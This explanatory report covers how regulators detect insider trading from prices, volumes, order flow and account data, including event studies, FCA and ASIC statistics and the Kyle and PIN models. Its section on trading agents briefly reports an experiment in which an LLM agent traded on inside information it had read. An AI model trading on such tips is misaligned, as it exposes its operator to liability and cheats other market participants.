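# Detecting insider trading by autonomous trading agents from market data

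## What insider trading is and what market data can show

Insider trading is buying or selling a security, such as a company's shares, using inside information, which is information that is not public and would move the security's price if it were. US law calls this material non-public information. Regulators and exchanges look for insider trading partly in market records of prices, volumes and orders. They depend on the same records when the trader is software that decides on its own trades.

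On November 18, 2025, after the market had closed, Nipun Kumar Jami, a project manager in San Jose, bought 50,000 shares of Semrush, a digital marketing company, for $344,461. Between November 14 and 18, he also spent about $171,000 on 2,600 call option contracts, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a set date. Before trading opened on November 19, Adobe announced that it would buy Semrush for $12 a share. The stock closed that day at $11.76, up 74%. Jami made $1.3 million on the shares and options. This account comes from *In the Matter of Nipun Kumar Jami* (2026), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets. According to the order, Jami's spouse worked on the takeover at Adobe and had mentioned it on November 7 while the couple were discussing their work schedules. Jami reported himself to the SEC in December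 and later settled without admitting its findings.

Taken by itself, the order for 50,000 shares could have come from a gambler with a hunch, or from an analyst who had studied Semrush's business, thought the shares were cheap and concluded that a larger company would probably bid for them. The order's size, price and time would have been the same. The options look more suspicious, since most of them would have expired worthless within weeks unless the stock rose, but people buy short-dated options on hunches too.

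The share price also showed little sign of a $12 bid. Semrush closed at $7.18 on October 14, the day Adobe made its offer in private, and at $6.76 on the last trading day before the news. The price could have risen and fallen back between those two closes.

Prices can also rise abnormally before an announcement without insider trading. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's market regulator, found abnormal price rises before 41.1% of UK takeover announcements in 2025 (*Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26*), but it warns that analysts or journalists who correctly predicted the targets could have caused such rises.

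### What makes a trade illegal

The US ban on insider trading is based on Rule 10b-5, a general rule against securities fraud that doesn't mention insider trading. Manabat's *Artificial Insider*, a law-journal note on AI and insider trading, traces how the SEC and the courts developed the ban from the 1960s onward. The modern test is in *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, a section of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A trade is illegal if the trader was aware of inside information at the time and trading breached a duty of trust or confidence. The trader may owe that duty to the company, its shareholders or the source of the information. Jami had no position at Semrush, but according to the SEC he owed a duty of confidentiality to his spouse. That is enough under the misappropriation theory, which the Supreme Court accepted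 in 1997.

Because of the duty requirement, some very well-informed trading is legal. In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding told Raymond Dirks, an analyst of insurance stocks, that the company's assets were vastly overstated. Dirks investigated and talked openly to clients about what he found. Five investment advisers sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding securities, and within two weeks the stock fell from $26 to under $15. Although the fraud was real, the SEC censured Dirks for spreading the allegations. The U.S. Supreme Court cleared him in *Dirks v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1983).

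The Court held that possessing non-public information does not by itself create a duty. A person who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty by tipping and the recipient knows or should know of the breach. Whether the tip was a breach depends largely on whether the insider stood to benefit personally. The employees who talked to Dirks had not breached any duty. The Court was also worried about inhibiting ordinary research by analysts, whose job is to try to "ferret out and analyze information", often by questioning company officers.

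Tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders, have a stricter rule. The SEC's *Tender Offers* (1980) bars anyone who holds material information about such an offer from trading if they know, or have reason to know, that the information is non-public and came from the bidder, the target or people acting for them. The rule applies even if the trader breached no duty. The SEC adopted it a few months after the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a financial printer's employee who had worked out the names of takeover targets from confidential information he saw at work.

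European law does not require such a duty for any kind of inside information. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), a person commits insider dealing by using inside information to trade, or to cancel or change an order already in the market. The information must be precise, non-public and likely to have a significant effect on the price. The ban covers directors, shareholders and employees who learn it through their position, people who get it through crime, and anyone else who "knows or ought to know" that it is inside information. The UK kept this rule almost word for word in its own version of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014*. Under this rule, Dirks's clients might well have committed insider dealing. If so, the same sales would be lawful in New York but unlawful in London, even though the trading record would be identical.

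### What a market records

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a number of shares. Offers to buy are bids, and offers to sell are asks. If the highest bid for a stock is $6.75 and the lowest ask is $6.77, the bid-ask spread is the two-cent gap between them. Volume is the number of shares that change hands over a period, and order flow is the sequence of buy and sell orders reaching the market.

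Someone who wants to buy 50,000 shares at once buys all the shares on sale at the lowest price, say $6.77, then all those at $6.78, and so on until the order is complete. How far the price moves for a trade of that size is the trade's price impact. Much of the detection literature relies on price impact because it is how private knowledge affects public prices. People who know about a takeover bid before it is announced buy shares, and their buying raises the price before the news does. A pension fund that buys 50,000 shares without any private knowledge also raises the price.

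A small insider trade may hardly move the price. The SEC (2026) charged a former AstraZeneca employee with buying 2,000 shares of Icosavax, half of them in his wife's account, before a takeover he had worked on. He made $10,006, according to the complaint, and agreed to settle. Orders of 1,000 shares are unlikely to stand out in a chart of prices or volumes.

### Market-level data, account-level data and private records

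Market-level data consist of prices, quotes and volumes with no record of who traded, but they can be very detailed. The SEC's *MIDAS* (2024) describes a system that collects about a billion records a day from 13 US stock exchanges, time-stamped to the microsecond. The records cover orders, changes, cancellations and completed trades, and include the bids and asks away from the best price that the public ticker leaves out. The SEC's list of what the system collects does not include traders' identities.

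Account-level data link orders and trades to an account, whether or not its owner is known. The main American source is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that records each order's origin, routing, changes, and execution or cancellation. It has not had to hold customers' names since January 2026, as the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains, but regulators can still follow one customer across brokers and markets by a coded identifier. To learn the customer's name, they have to ask the brokers, whose records also include the customer's address and employer.

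In the Semrush case, one customer sold about half a million dollars of other securities over eleven days and put roughly the same amount into a single stock and its options, finishing hours before a takeover announcement. This pattern is much harder to explain innocently than a single order for 50,000 shares, though a reckless investor acting on a theory could also have produced it.

Private records are the messages, phone records, testimony, file-access logs and other evidence that show what a trader knew and how the trader learned it. In May 2026 the SEC accused a lawyer of taking deal information from matters he was not staffed on. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), the SEC alleged that the information then passed through a network of 19 people, including friends, relatives and a hair stylist, who traded on it. The lawyer allegedly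 got some of it from confidential documents on a law firm's servers, according to the legal blog Securities Lawyer 101 (2026). An access log can show that a lawyer opened the file on somebody else's deal, which price data cannot. Sometimes there is no private record either, as with Jami, who learned his information in a conversation with his spouse.

"Market behavior alone" includes both market-level and account-level data, since both consist of orders and trades. It excludes private records. It also excludes the account holder's name and employer, because these are facts about a person that a regulator has to obtain separately. The two levels of data still differ greatly, and a method that works on account data may be useless to someone who sees only prices.

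### Detecting, identifying, proving

"Detecting insider trading" can mean any of three tasks, and they need different evidence:

1. detecting that someone traded on knowledge the market lacked, which economists call informed trading whether or not the knowledge was lawful;
2. identifying who did it;
3. showing that the knowledge was illicit.

Market-level data can help only with detecting informed trading, and even then they provide only hints. The FCA (2024) calls its statistics on prices and trading before announcements "indirect measures of insider trading".

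Identifying an inside trader requires account-level data and then the account holder's name, but the account holder may not be the person responsible. Half of the Icosavax shares were in a wife's account. In the law-firm case, the SEC's theory is that one person took the secrets and mostly other people traded on them. After finding the account, investigators still have to establish who was responsible.

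Market behavior cannot show that a trader's knowledge was illicit. In March 1973, a perfect detector of informed trading would have correctly raised an alarm about Equity Funding, because people were selling on knowledge the market lacked. But it could not have detected that the employees who talked had breached no duty. *5 Surprising Facts About Insider Trading*, an explainer from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, notes that a chief executive may generally buy her own company's shares, but not if she knows that the company will announce its sale the next day. Her purchase order is identical in both cases. Under the US rule, an executive may even trade lawfully while holding a secret if she is carrying out a qualifying plan that she adopted before she learned it.

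### Trading agents

An autonomous trading agent is software that decides on and places trades without a person approving each one. Three kinds matter here, and inside information reaches each differently. A rule-based agent follows instructions its programmers wrote, such as buying when the price crosses a certain line, so it acts on inside information only if that information gets into the data its rules use. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It could learn to profit from a data feed that leaks inside information without having any concept of inside information. An LLM agent uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to make decisions, and it can read text and call tools such as a broker's order system. It can come across a tip in an email or a chat message, as an employee might, and Manabat describes an experiment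 in which an LLM agent traded on what it had learned.

Manabat found no US statute or SEC rule written for insider trading by AI. The existing rules apply to persons, which in the EU regulation means human beings and legal entities such as companies, so liability presumably falls on whoever runs the agent. It is unclear what that person was "aware" of when only the software had read the tip. The US defense for trading plans can cover trades under a written formula, algorithm or computer program that the person adopted in good faith before learning any inside information, so an agent that follows fixed rules could qualify. An agent that makes new decisions each day after reading the news and its owner's email fits the defense much less well.

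### How to judge a test

A false positive is an innocent trade or announcement that a test flags. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test catches. The base rate is the share of examined cases that involve misconduct, and the chance that a flagged case is real depends heavily on it. If one announcement in a hundred involves misconduct, a test that catches every such case and wrongly flags only 5% of the innocent ones produces about five false positives for each real case.

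Nobody knows the base rate of insider trading, because every count omits undetected cases. The FCA's 41.1% does not measure this rate, because it counts price moves, some of which had innocent causes, and omits insiders whose trades did not move the price in the two days before the news.

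## Event studies: abnormal prices and volumes before news, 1969 to 2026

The FCA's figure of 41.1% comes from an event study, a test of whether a price or volume moved abnormally around an announcement. The method dates from 1969, when the economists Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll published a study of share prices around stock splits to find out how quickly prices adjust to new information. Regulators apply the method to the days before an announcement, when the information should still be secret and should not yet affect the price.

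### The calculation

An event study of possible insider trading compares two periods. The event window is the short period just before the announcement, often two to five days, when insiders may have been trading. The estimation window is a longer, earlier period from which the analyst estimates how the stock normally behaves. A gap of about ten days usually separates the two, so that early leaks don't distort that estimate.

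The stock's return on day t is the percentage change in its closing price P:

Rₜ = (Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁) / Pₜ₋₁

The analyst then estimates the return the stock would have earned without the event. The mean model uses the stock's average daily return over the estimation window:

E(Rₜ) = average of R over the estimation window

The market model also allows for what the whole market did that day:

E(Rₜ) = α + β × Rₘₜ

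Here Rₘₜ is the return on a market index, and a regression over the estimation window gives α and β. A stock with a β of 1.5 has tended to rise by 1.5% when the index rose by 1%.

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the abnormal returns over the event window:

ARₜ = Rₜ − E(Rₜ)

CAR = sum of ARₜ over the event window

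Suppose a share closes at 200p, 206p and 209.3p on successive days, and the company announces a takeover the next morning. The two daily returns are 3.0% and 1.6%. If the share's average daily return is 0.05%, the mean model gives a CAR of 4.5%.

Whether 4.5% is abnormal depends on how much the share usually moves. Say its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%. If each day is independent of the next, the standard deviation over two days is 2% × √2, or about 2.8%. A normally distributed return exceeds 1.28 standard deviations one time in ten and 2.33 standard deviations one time in a hundred, so the thresholds are:

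- 90th percentile: 1.28 × 2.83% ≈ 3.6%
- 99th percentile (a 1% test): 2.33 × 2.83% ≈ 6.6%

The 4.5% rise exceeds the 90th-percentile threshold but is not significant at the 1% level. A share like this one would rise that much by chance in about 6% of two-day periods.

The result also depends on the model of normal returns and the length of the event window. If the index had risen 1% on both days and the share had a β of 1 and an α of zero, the market model would give a CAR of only 2.6%, which fails both tests. Lengthening the event window to ten days would catch insiders who bought earlier, but it would raise the 90th-percentile threshold to about 8.1%, because ordinary price movements add up to more over ten days than over two.

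Share prices make extreme moves more often than a normal distribution implies, so regulators tend to base the threshold on the stock's own history. The FCA calculates the CAR for many two-day stretches in the estimation window and checks whether the CAR for the stretch before the announcement ranks above 90% of them.

### How far insiders move prices

An event study can catch insiders only if their trades move the price, or if other traders notice them and follow. Meulbroek (1992), in *An Empirical Analysis of Illegal Insider Trading*, used mostly unexplored SEC data to identify the days on which insiders had traded illegally. The abnormal return on those days averaged 3%. Almost half of the price rise before takeover announcements came on days when a known insider was trading.

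That is good evidence that illegal trading can move prices. For the share in the example, though, a 3% move on one day and none on the other would fall short of the two-day threshold of 3.6%. Meulbroek's sample also included only insiders the SEC had found. If price jumps helped draw the SEC's attention, insiders as a whole probably move prices by less than 3%. More than half of the rise before takeovers came on days when these insiders did not trade, and the buyers on those days may have been undiscovered insiders or investors who had guessed right.

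### The UK statistic and its floor of 10%

In 2006 Dubow and Monteiro, two researchers at the Financial Services Authority (the FCA's predecessor), turned the event study into a measure of a whole market. They divided the number of announcements that followed an abnormal price move by the number of all significant announcements in their sample. A 2007 revision of this Market Cleanliness Statistic refined the market model for ordinary company announcements but kept the simpler mean model for takeovers. The regulator has published a version of the statistic since 2008, and later dropped the ordinary announcements because it doubted the quality of the data.

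In *Why has the FCA's market cleanliness statistic for takeover announcements decreased since 2009?* (2014), Goldman, Hunt and colleagues set out the version of the statistic that lasted until 2024. They calculated the target's cumulative abnormal return (CAR) over the two trading days before the first public announcement of each bid, using closing prices and the mean model. The estimation window ran from 250 to 11 trading days before the announcement. If the CAR exceeded the 90th percentile for that stock, the announcement counted as abnormal.

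By definition, a tenth of a stock's ordinary two-day returns lie above its 90th percentile. A market with no insider trading at all would therefore score about 10% on average, as Goldman and colleagues point out. They call the choice of 90% "essentially arbitrary". Recalculating the statistic with stricter thresholds shows how much depends on it:

| Threshold | Expected by chance | 2007–2009 | 2010–2013 |
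|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 10% | 29.5% | 18.5% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 9.8% | 4.4% |

In both periods, the share of UK takeover announcements flagged was well above chance at every threshold. Results for single years are much less certain because each year has few takeovers. In 2009 the statistic flagged 44 of 144 announcements, when chance alone would have produced about 14. In 2013 it flagged 8 of 53, when chance would have produced about 5. Even with no insider trading, a result at least that high would occur in about one year in six.

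Goldman and colleagues tried to explain the fall between the two periods. The fall remained when they changed the threshold, the event window and the model of expected returns, and differences in the companies that received bids didn't account for it. It came in the last quarter of 2009, a few months after the regulator won its first criminal conviction for insider trading, so deterrence is a plausible cause. But the researchers also considered that insiders might have started trading in ways that moved prices less, which would also lower the statistic.

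The FCA's measure of suspect share dealing before takeovers fell to 10% in 2018, the lowest since 2006 (Jones, 2019, for Reuters). It had been 22% a year earlier, according to City A.M.'s *Annual fall in suspect share dealing occurring before takeovers, FCA report finds*. Reuters wrote that the fall would help the FCA show that its work against market abuse was succeeding. A figure of 10% is expected in a clean market, so the 2018 result gives no sign of insider trading before takeovers. It doesn't rule it out, since small insider trades may not move the price.

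Three years later the statistic fell to 7.7%, below its own floor. In *Market cleanliness statistics 2021/22*, the FCA suggested that this was because the estimation windows for many 2021 takeovers included the volatile markets that followed the Covid shock of March 2020. Large moves had been normal for those stocks during that period, so the thresholds were high and suspicious rises in 2021 may have looked ordinary.

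### Intraday prices and the market comparison test

The FCA changed how it calculates its market cleanliness statistic in November 2024. Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues (2024), in *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology*, had found three faults in the old method. It excluded trading on the day of the announcement, although 35% of takeover announcements in 2023 came while the market was open. It also excluded companies that had received another bid within the past year, and it did not adjust for turbulent markets.

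The new method uses prices at five-minute intervals. The event window covers the 48 hours that end five minutes before the announcement, and the estimation window is 60 trading days long instead of 240. A market comparison test then replaces the old threshold:

1. The FCA calculates the target's CAR over the event window and ranks it against the target's own CARs in the estimation window. This gives a percentile.
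2. It does the same for 500 randomly chosen stocks from the FTSE All-Share index over the same 48 hours.
3. It ranks the target's percentile among the percentiles of all these stocks. The announcement counts as abnormal only if the target is in the top tenth.

When Rahimi and colleagues applied the comparison to daily prices, five takeover targets from 2022 were no longer flagged. Their price moves ranked between the 90th and 99th percentiles of their own histories, but only between the 63rd and 82nd among other stocks that week, many of which were also moving unusually. Eight targets from 2023 were newly flagged because their moves, though below their own 90th percentiles, stood out in a quiet market.

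The figures show only that the two tests disagreed. The researchers call the corrections "false positives" and "false negatives", but those terms are too strong because nobody had established whether anyone traded on inside information in any of the cases.

The new method produces much higher results. The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2023/24* gives 35.3% for 2022, compared with 25% under the old method, and attributes the increase to the change in method, not to more abuse. Most of the increase comes from using intraday prices. Between 2020 and 2023, switching to intraday data added 35 abnormal announcements under the old test, 26 of them made during market hours.

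Some of those same-day rises may have little to do with insiders. Under the UK's Takeover Code, a company may have to announce that it is in talks because its share price has moved suspiciously. Goldman and colleagues found that such announcements made up 42% of the total in 2008 and about 20% from 2010 to 2013. Suppose a newspaper website reports a possible bid at ten in the morning, readers buy the shares, and the company confirms the talks at noon. Someone leaked the story, but the buyers acted on published news. The new method would count that morning's rise, which the old one left out.

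The statistic rose from 37.8% in 2024 to 41.1% in 2025. If takeover targets otherwise behave like the comparison stocks, chance alone would still put about 10% of them in the top tenth. The 2025 figure would then arise if about 35% of targets had price rises with a real cause and a tenth of the rest were flagged by luck. Luck would explain about one flag in six. The real causes would include insider trading, press speculation, and large legitimate trades that happened to come just before the news.

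### Australia's stricter test

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) uses a 1% threshold. It looks at all announcements that had a material effect on the price, of which takeovers are only about 2%, and counts a rise before good news or a fall before bad news. ASIC's *Review of Australian equity market cleanliness* (2016) describes a five-day event window and a 240-day estimation window. Expected returns come from the capital asset pricing model, a relative of the market model that starts from the risk-free interest rate:

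E(Rₜ) = R_f + β × (Rₘₜ − R_f)

The share in the earlier example would have to rise about 10.4% over five days to pass a test this strict, compared with 3.6% over two days under the old UK rule.

ASIC found abnormal moves before 10.0% of announcements from 2006 to 2010 and 7.0% from 2011 to 2015. The share rose from 7% in 2019 to 17% in 2020, during the pandemic, and had fallen to 6% by 2023, according to ASIC's *Review of Australian equity market cleanliness* (2024).

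The UK and Australian figures can't be safely compared, because the two regulators studied different kinds of announcement over different windows. The UK's 29.5% for 2007 to 2009 is about three times Australia's 10.0%, but at the 1% threshold the UK figure for those years was 9.8%, which removes the gap.

Disclosure rules also distort the results of a two-day test. Where companies must announce talks early, as in the UK, a leak and the announcement tend to fall close together, so a two-day window catches the price rise. If companies announce only a formal offer, insiders may have finished buying weeks before the window opens. Goldman and colleagues cite a study of Mexico in which company news had no effect on share prices, apparently because everything had leaked long before, and a two-day test would have rated that market as very clean.

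They conclude that regulators should not compare these statistics across countries. ASIC nevertheless cites a ten-country comparison by SS&C Intralinks, a financial technology firm, and City, University of London, as evidence that Australia's market is among the cleanest in the world. That comparison found abnormal price rises before 4.8% of UK deals in 2022. The FCA's figures for the same year are 25% under its old method and 35.3% under its new one. Because the figures for one country in one year vary this widely, the level of such a statistic is weak evidence of how much insider trading there was. A change over time under a constant method is better evidence.

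### Volume before announcements

Insiders can buy from willing sellers without pushing the price up much, but their purchases still add to volume. The FCA's *Abnormal Trading Volume Ratio* introduced a separate test for unusual volume. The test covers all unexpected announcements that could move a price, not just takeovers, and includes contracts for difference and spread bets, which let people bet on a share price without owning the share.

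The FCA divides the 30 working days before an announcement into a benchmark of 20 days and an announcement period of 10. It adjusts trading volumes for activity in the wider market, then compares the two periods using Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ, at the 5% level. It tests shares and derivatives separately and raises a flag if volume rises significantly in either.

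In 2025 the FCA found abnormal volume before 154 of 1,898 announcements, or 8.1%. In 2024 it was 89 of 1,585, or 5.6%.

Chance alone would also produce some flags under this measure, although the FCA doesn't state how many. If the 5% is split evenly between rises and falls, as in the usual form of the test, chance would produce a rise in 2.5% of cases for shares and 2.5% for derivatives. Together they would flag up to about 5% of announcements even without insider trading. The rate could be higher because busy trading days tend to follow one another and the test treats them as independent. The 2024 result is barely distinguishable from chance. In 2025 there were about 60 more flags than the roughly 94 expected by chance, but the FCA notes that volatile markets may have contributed.

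### Looking at accounts

Price and volume tests use market-level data, so they can't distinguish trading by one insider from trading by many people who read the same rumor. The FCA and ASIC therefore also publish measures based on account-level data.

The UK version is the Potentially Anomalous Trading Ratio. The FCA's *Potentially Anomalous Trading Ratio 2019/20* explains how it picks out trading before price-sensitive news that was followed by a significant price change. An account's trading counts as potentially anomalous if it meets three criteria:

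- the account does not typically trade in that security;
- it traded significantly more in the direction that the news would reward;
- it made a significant profit from positions it took shortly before the announcement.

The FCA compares each account's trading with its past trading to exclude what is probably legitimate, such as hedging or a well-researched investment. It leaves out small profits because they are more likely to be luck. Its ratio is the value of the potentially anomalous trading divided by the value of all trading in the same periods before announcements.

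Assuming Jami had not traded Semrush before, his purchases would fit this description well, but so would a lucky investor's. The FCA says its officers must investigate before they can tell whether there are grounds to suspect misconduct.

The ratio was 5.5% in 2025, up from 4.1% in 2024. The FCA's latest page dates both figures to 2024, but the data table in *OE-M08* assigns 5.5% to 2025, and *Market cleanliness statistics 2024/25* confirms 4.1% for 2024. About 0.5% of UK trading in 2025 took place in the sensitive periods the ratio covers, so the suspicious part was roughly 0.03% of all trading.

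| Year | Takeovers after an abnormal price rise (new method) | Announcements after abnormal volume | Potentially anomalous share of trading before news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 35.3% | 8% | 4.7% |
| 2023 | 30.3% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 37.8% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 41.1% | 8.1% | 5.5% |

All three measures rose in 2025. They draw on different data, so their joint rise is better evidence of a real change than a rise in any one alone. But the change may not have been in insider trading, because more takeover rumors in the press could also have raised all three.

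ASIC's account measure similarly looks for accounts that traded profitably in the ten trading days before an announcement and in a way that was unusual compared with the previous 60. From November 2018 to April 2024, 0.56% of the accounts that traded before an announcement met both criteria, and they were responsible for 4.75% of the volume. ASIC considers this measure more robust than its price-based one, partly because volatile markets can move prices without any insider trading.

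The pandemic supports the point about volatility. The price measure more than doubled in 2020, while the share of anomalous accounts rose from 0.48% to 0.69% between one half-year and the next. Part of that smaller rise may also be innocent, because many people opened trading accounts in 2020 and a new account looks unusual the first time it trades a stock. A newly launched trading agent's account might look unusual for the same reason.

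ASIC's two measures also lead to opposite conclusions about where insider trading is more common. From 2019 to 2024, prices moved abnormally before only 2.3% of takeover and merger announcements, compared with 9.5% of other announcements. Yet the proportion of anomalous accounts was twice as high before takeovers and mergers, at 1.09% compared with 0.53%. According to ASIC, these deals tend to involve larger companies with heavily traded shares, and insiders may know about them months ahead, so their buying has little effect on the price in the five days before the announcement.

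Company size shows the same reversal. Abnormal price moves were half as common among the largest fifth of companies as among the smallest fifth, but the largest fifth had the highest proportion of anomalous accounts. Some of this is because the account measure requires a substantial profit, which is harder to make in a small, rarely traded stock. The rest is consistent with insiders preferring shares in which their orders are hard to notice.

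## Models that infer informed trading from order flow, 1985 to 2012

Two papers from 1985 gave mathematical form to the idea that insiders hide among other traders, and the later measures in this line of research build on one or the other. Both model trading from the perspective of a market maker, a dealer who continually offers to buy and sell a security and usually doesn't know who is on the other side of the trade.

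### Why market makers widen the spread

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that informed trading alone would create a spread between the bid and the ask, even if market makers had no costs and made no profit. In the model, customers arrive one at a time and anonymously. Each can buy one share at the ask, sell one at the bid, or leave. Some customers know more about the share's value than the market maker does. They buy when the ask is too low and sell when the bid is too high, so the market maker loses to them on average, a problem economists call adverse selection, and has to recover the money from everyone else.

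Suppose a share will be worth either $60 or $40, with equal probability. One customer in five knows which, and the other four buy or sell at random. A market maker who bought and sold at $50 would break even with the uninformed customers and lose $10 to each informed one.

To break even overall, the market maker has to set the ask at the share's average value given that the next customer wants to buy. If the share is worth $60, 60% of customers buy: all of the informed ones and half of the rest. If it is worth $40, only 40% do. A purchase therefore raises the probability of the higher value from 50% to 60%, and the ask is:

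0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $40 = $52

By the same reasoning, the bid is $48. One buyer in five is informed and costs the market maker $8. The other four overpay by $2 each on average, which exactly covers the loss.

After one purchase, the market maker revises the quotes to $50 and $53.85. A run of purchases can therefore raise the price before any news comes out, which is what researchers look for in an event study.

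The spread widens if informed customers become more numerous or better informed. If two customers in five knew the value, the spread would be $8 instead of $4. When ordinary customers are sensitive to price, enough informed customers can drive them away and shut the market down. Glosten and Milgrom point out that such a market stays closed until the insiders leave or the information gets out some other way.

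A wide spread is therefore a possible sign of informed trading, but a poor one. Real market makers have costs that also widen the spread, so an analyst has to separate these from the part that Glosten and Harris (1988), in *Components of the bid/ask spread*, call the adverse-selection component. Informed customers may also just be unusually good at interpreting public information, as Glosten and Milgrom allow.

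### Kyle's insider

Glosten and Milgrom's customers trade one share at a time. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, let an insider choose how many shares to buy, knowing that a larger order would move the price further. The simplest version of the model has a single round of trading:

- The share's current price is p₀. Its final value v comes from a normal distribution with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ.
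- One insider knows v and orders x shares, where a negative x is a sale. The insider cares only about expected profit.
- Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to v, order a total of u shares. This total comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ, and is independent of v.
- Market makers see only the combined order, x + u. Competition forces them to set the price p at the value they expect given that total.

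Kyle proved that the model has exactly one equilibrium in which the insider and the market makers both follow linear rules:

x = β(v − p₀), where β = σᵤ / σᵥ

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = σᵥ / (2σᵤ)

β is the number of shares the insider buys for each dollar by which the share is underpriced. λ, known as Kyle's lambda, is the number of dollars by which each share of net buying raises the price.

The formulas follow from two conditions. Noise orders average zero, so an insider who buys x shares expects a price of p₀ + λx and a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. This profit is largest when x = (v − p₀) / 2λ, so β = 1 / 2λ. Market makers, for their part, need the λ that best predicts v from the total order, which is the slope of a regression:

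λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)

Solving the two equations together gives the values above.

Take a share priced at $50 whose value has a standard deviation of $5, and noise orders with a standard deviation of 10,000 shares. Then β is 2,000 shares per dollar and λ is $0.00025 per share, so it takes net buying of 4,000 shares to raise the price by $1. If the insider knows that the share is worth $60, the best order is 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 shares. Other orders would earn less:

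| Insider's order | Expected price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shares | $52.50 | $75,000 |
| 20,000 shares | $55.00 | $100,000 |
| 30,000 shares | $57.50 | $75,000 |
| 40,000 shares | $60.00 | $0 |

The insider expects the price to rise from $50 to $55, halfway to $60, and doesn't buy more because each extra share raises the price of all the others. The actual price also depends on the noise traders. If they sell 10,000 more shares than they buy, the price will rise only to $52.50. About one time in 44, they will sell so much that the price falls below $50 despite the insider's buying.

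### What the model implies for detection

Before anyone else knows the share's value, the insider's order looks like noise. The order is β times the gap between value and price. That gap has a standard deviation of σᵥ, so the order has a standard deviation of βσᵥ = σᵤ, or 10,000 shares in the example. The noise traders' order, which Kyle calls "camouflage", has the same standard deviation, and both orders are normally distributed with a mean of zero. A market maker who could see the two orders separately but without names could not tell from their sizes which came from the insider.

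The total is slightly more revealing. Total orders have a standard deviation of about 14,100 shares with an insider in the market, compared with 10,000 from noise traders alone. Net buying of 20,000 shares is about twice as likely with an insider as without one. This is weak evidence, and an analyst can use it only if they know what order flow looks like without an insider.

Insiders are much easier to detect once the value is public, because their trades can then be seen to have been in the right direction, which a noise trader's are only half the time. One correct trade is weak evidence, but a noise trader would get ten in a row right only about once in a thousand attempts. The FCA and ASIC can therefore learn more from trading accounts after an announcement than a market maker can learn from orders before it.

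Kyle also studied a model with many rounds of trading, in which the insider spreads purchases out and the price absorbs the information gradually. As trading becomes continuous, the price follows a random walk with constant volatility and reaches the true value by the end. Someone watching only the price would see no burst of volatility and no predictable trend.

One of the model's predictions fits poorly with the Australian evidence. If noise trading doubles, the insider's best order doubles to 40,000 shares and the expected profit doubles to $200,000, but the expected price stays at $55. Heavier trading therefore shouldn't make the price move smaller, yet ASIC found fewer abnormal price moves at the largest companies. Real insiders may not increase their orders in proportion to noise trading because they run out of money or worry about getting caught. Kyle's model includes neither constraint,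 though later economists added penalties to it.

Researchers estimate λ from market-level data by regressing price changes over short intervals on net buying. A high λ means that market makers expect a lot of private information relative to noise, but it doesn't show that anyone is trading on such information. In the one-period model, λ is $0.00025 whether the insider knows that the share is worth $60 or $50.10, because market makers set their pricing rule before they see the order.

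### PIN: comparing days with and without private information

Kyle's model assumes an insider is always present. Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman (1996) instead assume that private information arrives only on some days, so the other days provide a baseline for ordinary trading. Their measure, the probability of informed trading (PIN), requires only the number of buy and sell orders each day.

The model works as follows:

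1. Before trading starts, informed traders receive private news with probability α. The news may be good or bad.
2. Uninformed traders send an average of ε buy orders and ε sell orders, whether or not there is news.
3. If the news is good, informed traders add an average of μ buy orders. If it is bad, they add μ sell orders. With no news, they stay out.

Informed traders therefore send μ orders on a fraction α of days, or αμ a day on average. Uninformed traders send 2ε a day. PIN is the informed share of all orders:

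PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

If α is 0.4, μ is 300 and ε is 500, and good and bad news are equally likely, the model expects three kinds of day:

| Day | Probability | Average buys | Average sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private news | 60% | 500 | 500 |
| Good private news | 20% | 800 | 500 |
| Bad private news | 20% | 500 | 800 |

PIN = (0.4 × 300) / (0.4 × 300 + 2 × 500) = 120 / 1,120 ≈ 10.7%

The PIN of 10.7% is a long-run average for the stock. The share of informed orders is about 23% on days with private news and zero on other days. PIN is therefore unsuitable for deciding whether someone had inside information on a particular day.

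Analysts can't observe α, μ or ε directly, so they usually take daily counts, often for a whole year, and find the values that would make those counts most likely. The counts are also estimates, because trade records often don't show whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. Analysts infer this by comparing the trade's price with the bid and the ask.

Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara show in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012) that if good and bad news are equally likely, Glosten and Milgrom's spread at the start of the day equals PIN times the difference between the share's high and low values. For a share worth either $60 or $40, a PIN of 10.7% implies a spread of $2.14.

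The main empirical result from Easley, Kiefer and colleagues was that heavily traded stocks have lower PINs. These stocks don't necessarily have fewer insiders. Raising ε in the example from 500 to 5,000 would lower PIN to 1.2% without changing the number of informed orders.

### What else PIN picks up

PIN attributes unusual buying or selling to informed trading, but imbalances have many other causes. Suppose a stock would otherwise have 500 buys and 500 sells in a day, and a pension fund invests new contributions by splitting a large purchase into 300 small orders. The day would then have 800 buys and 500 sells, the same counts as if informed traders had placed those 300 orders on good private news.

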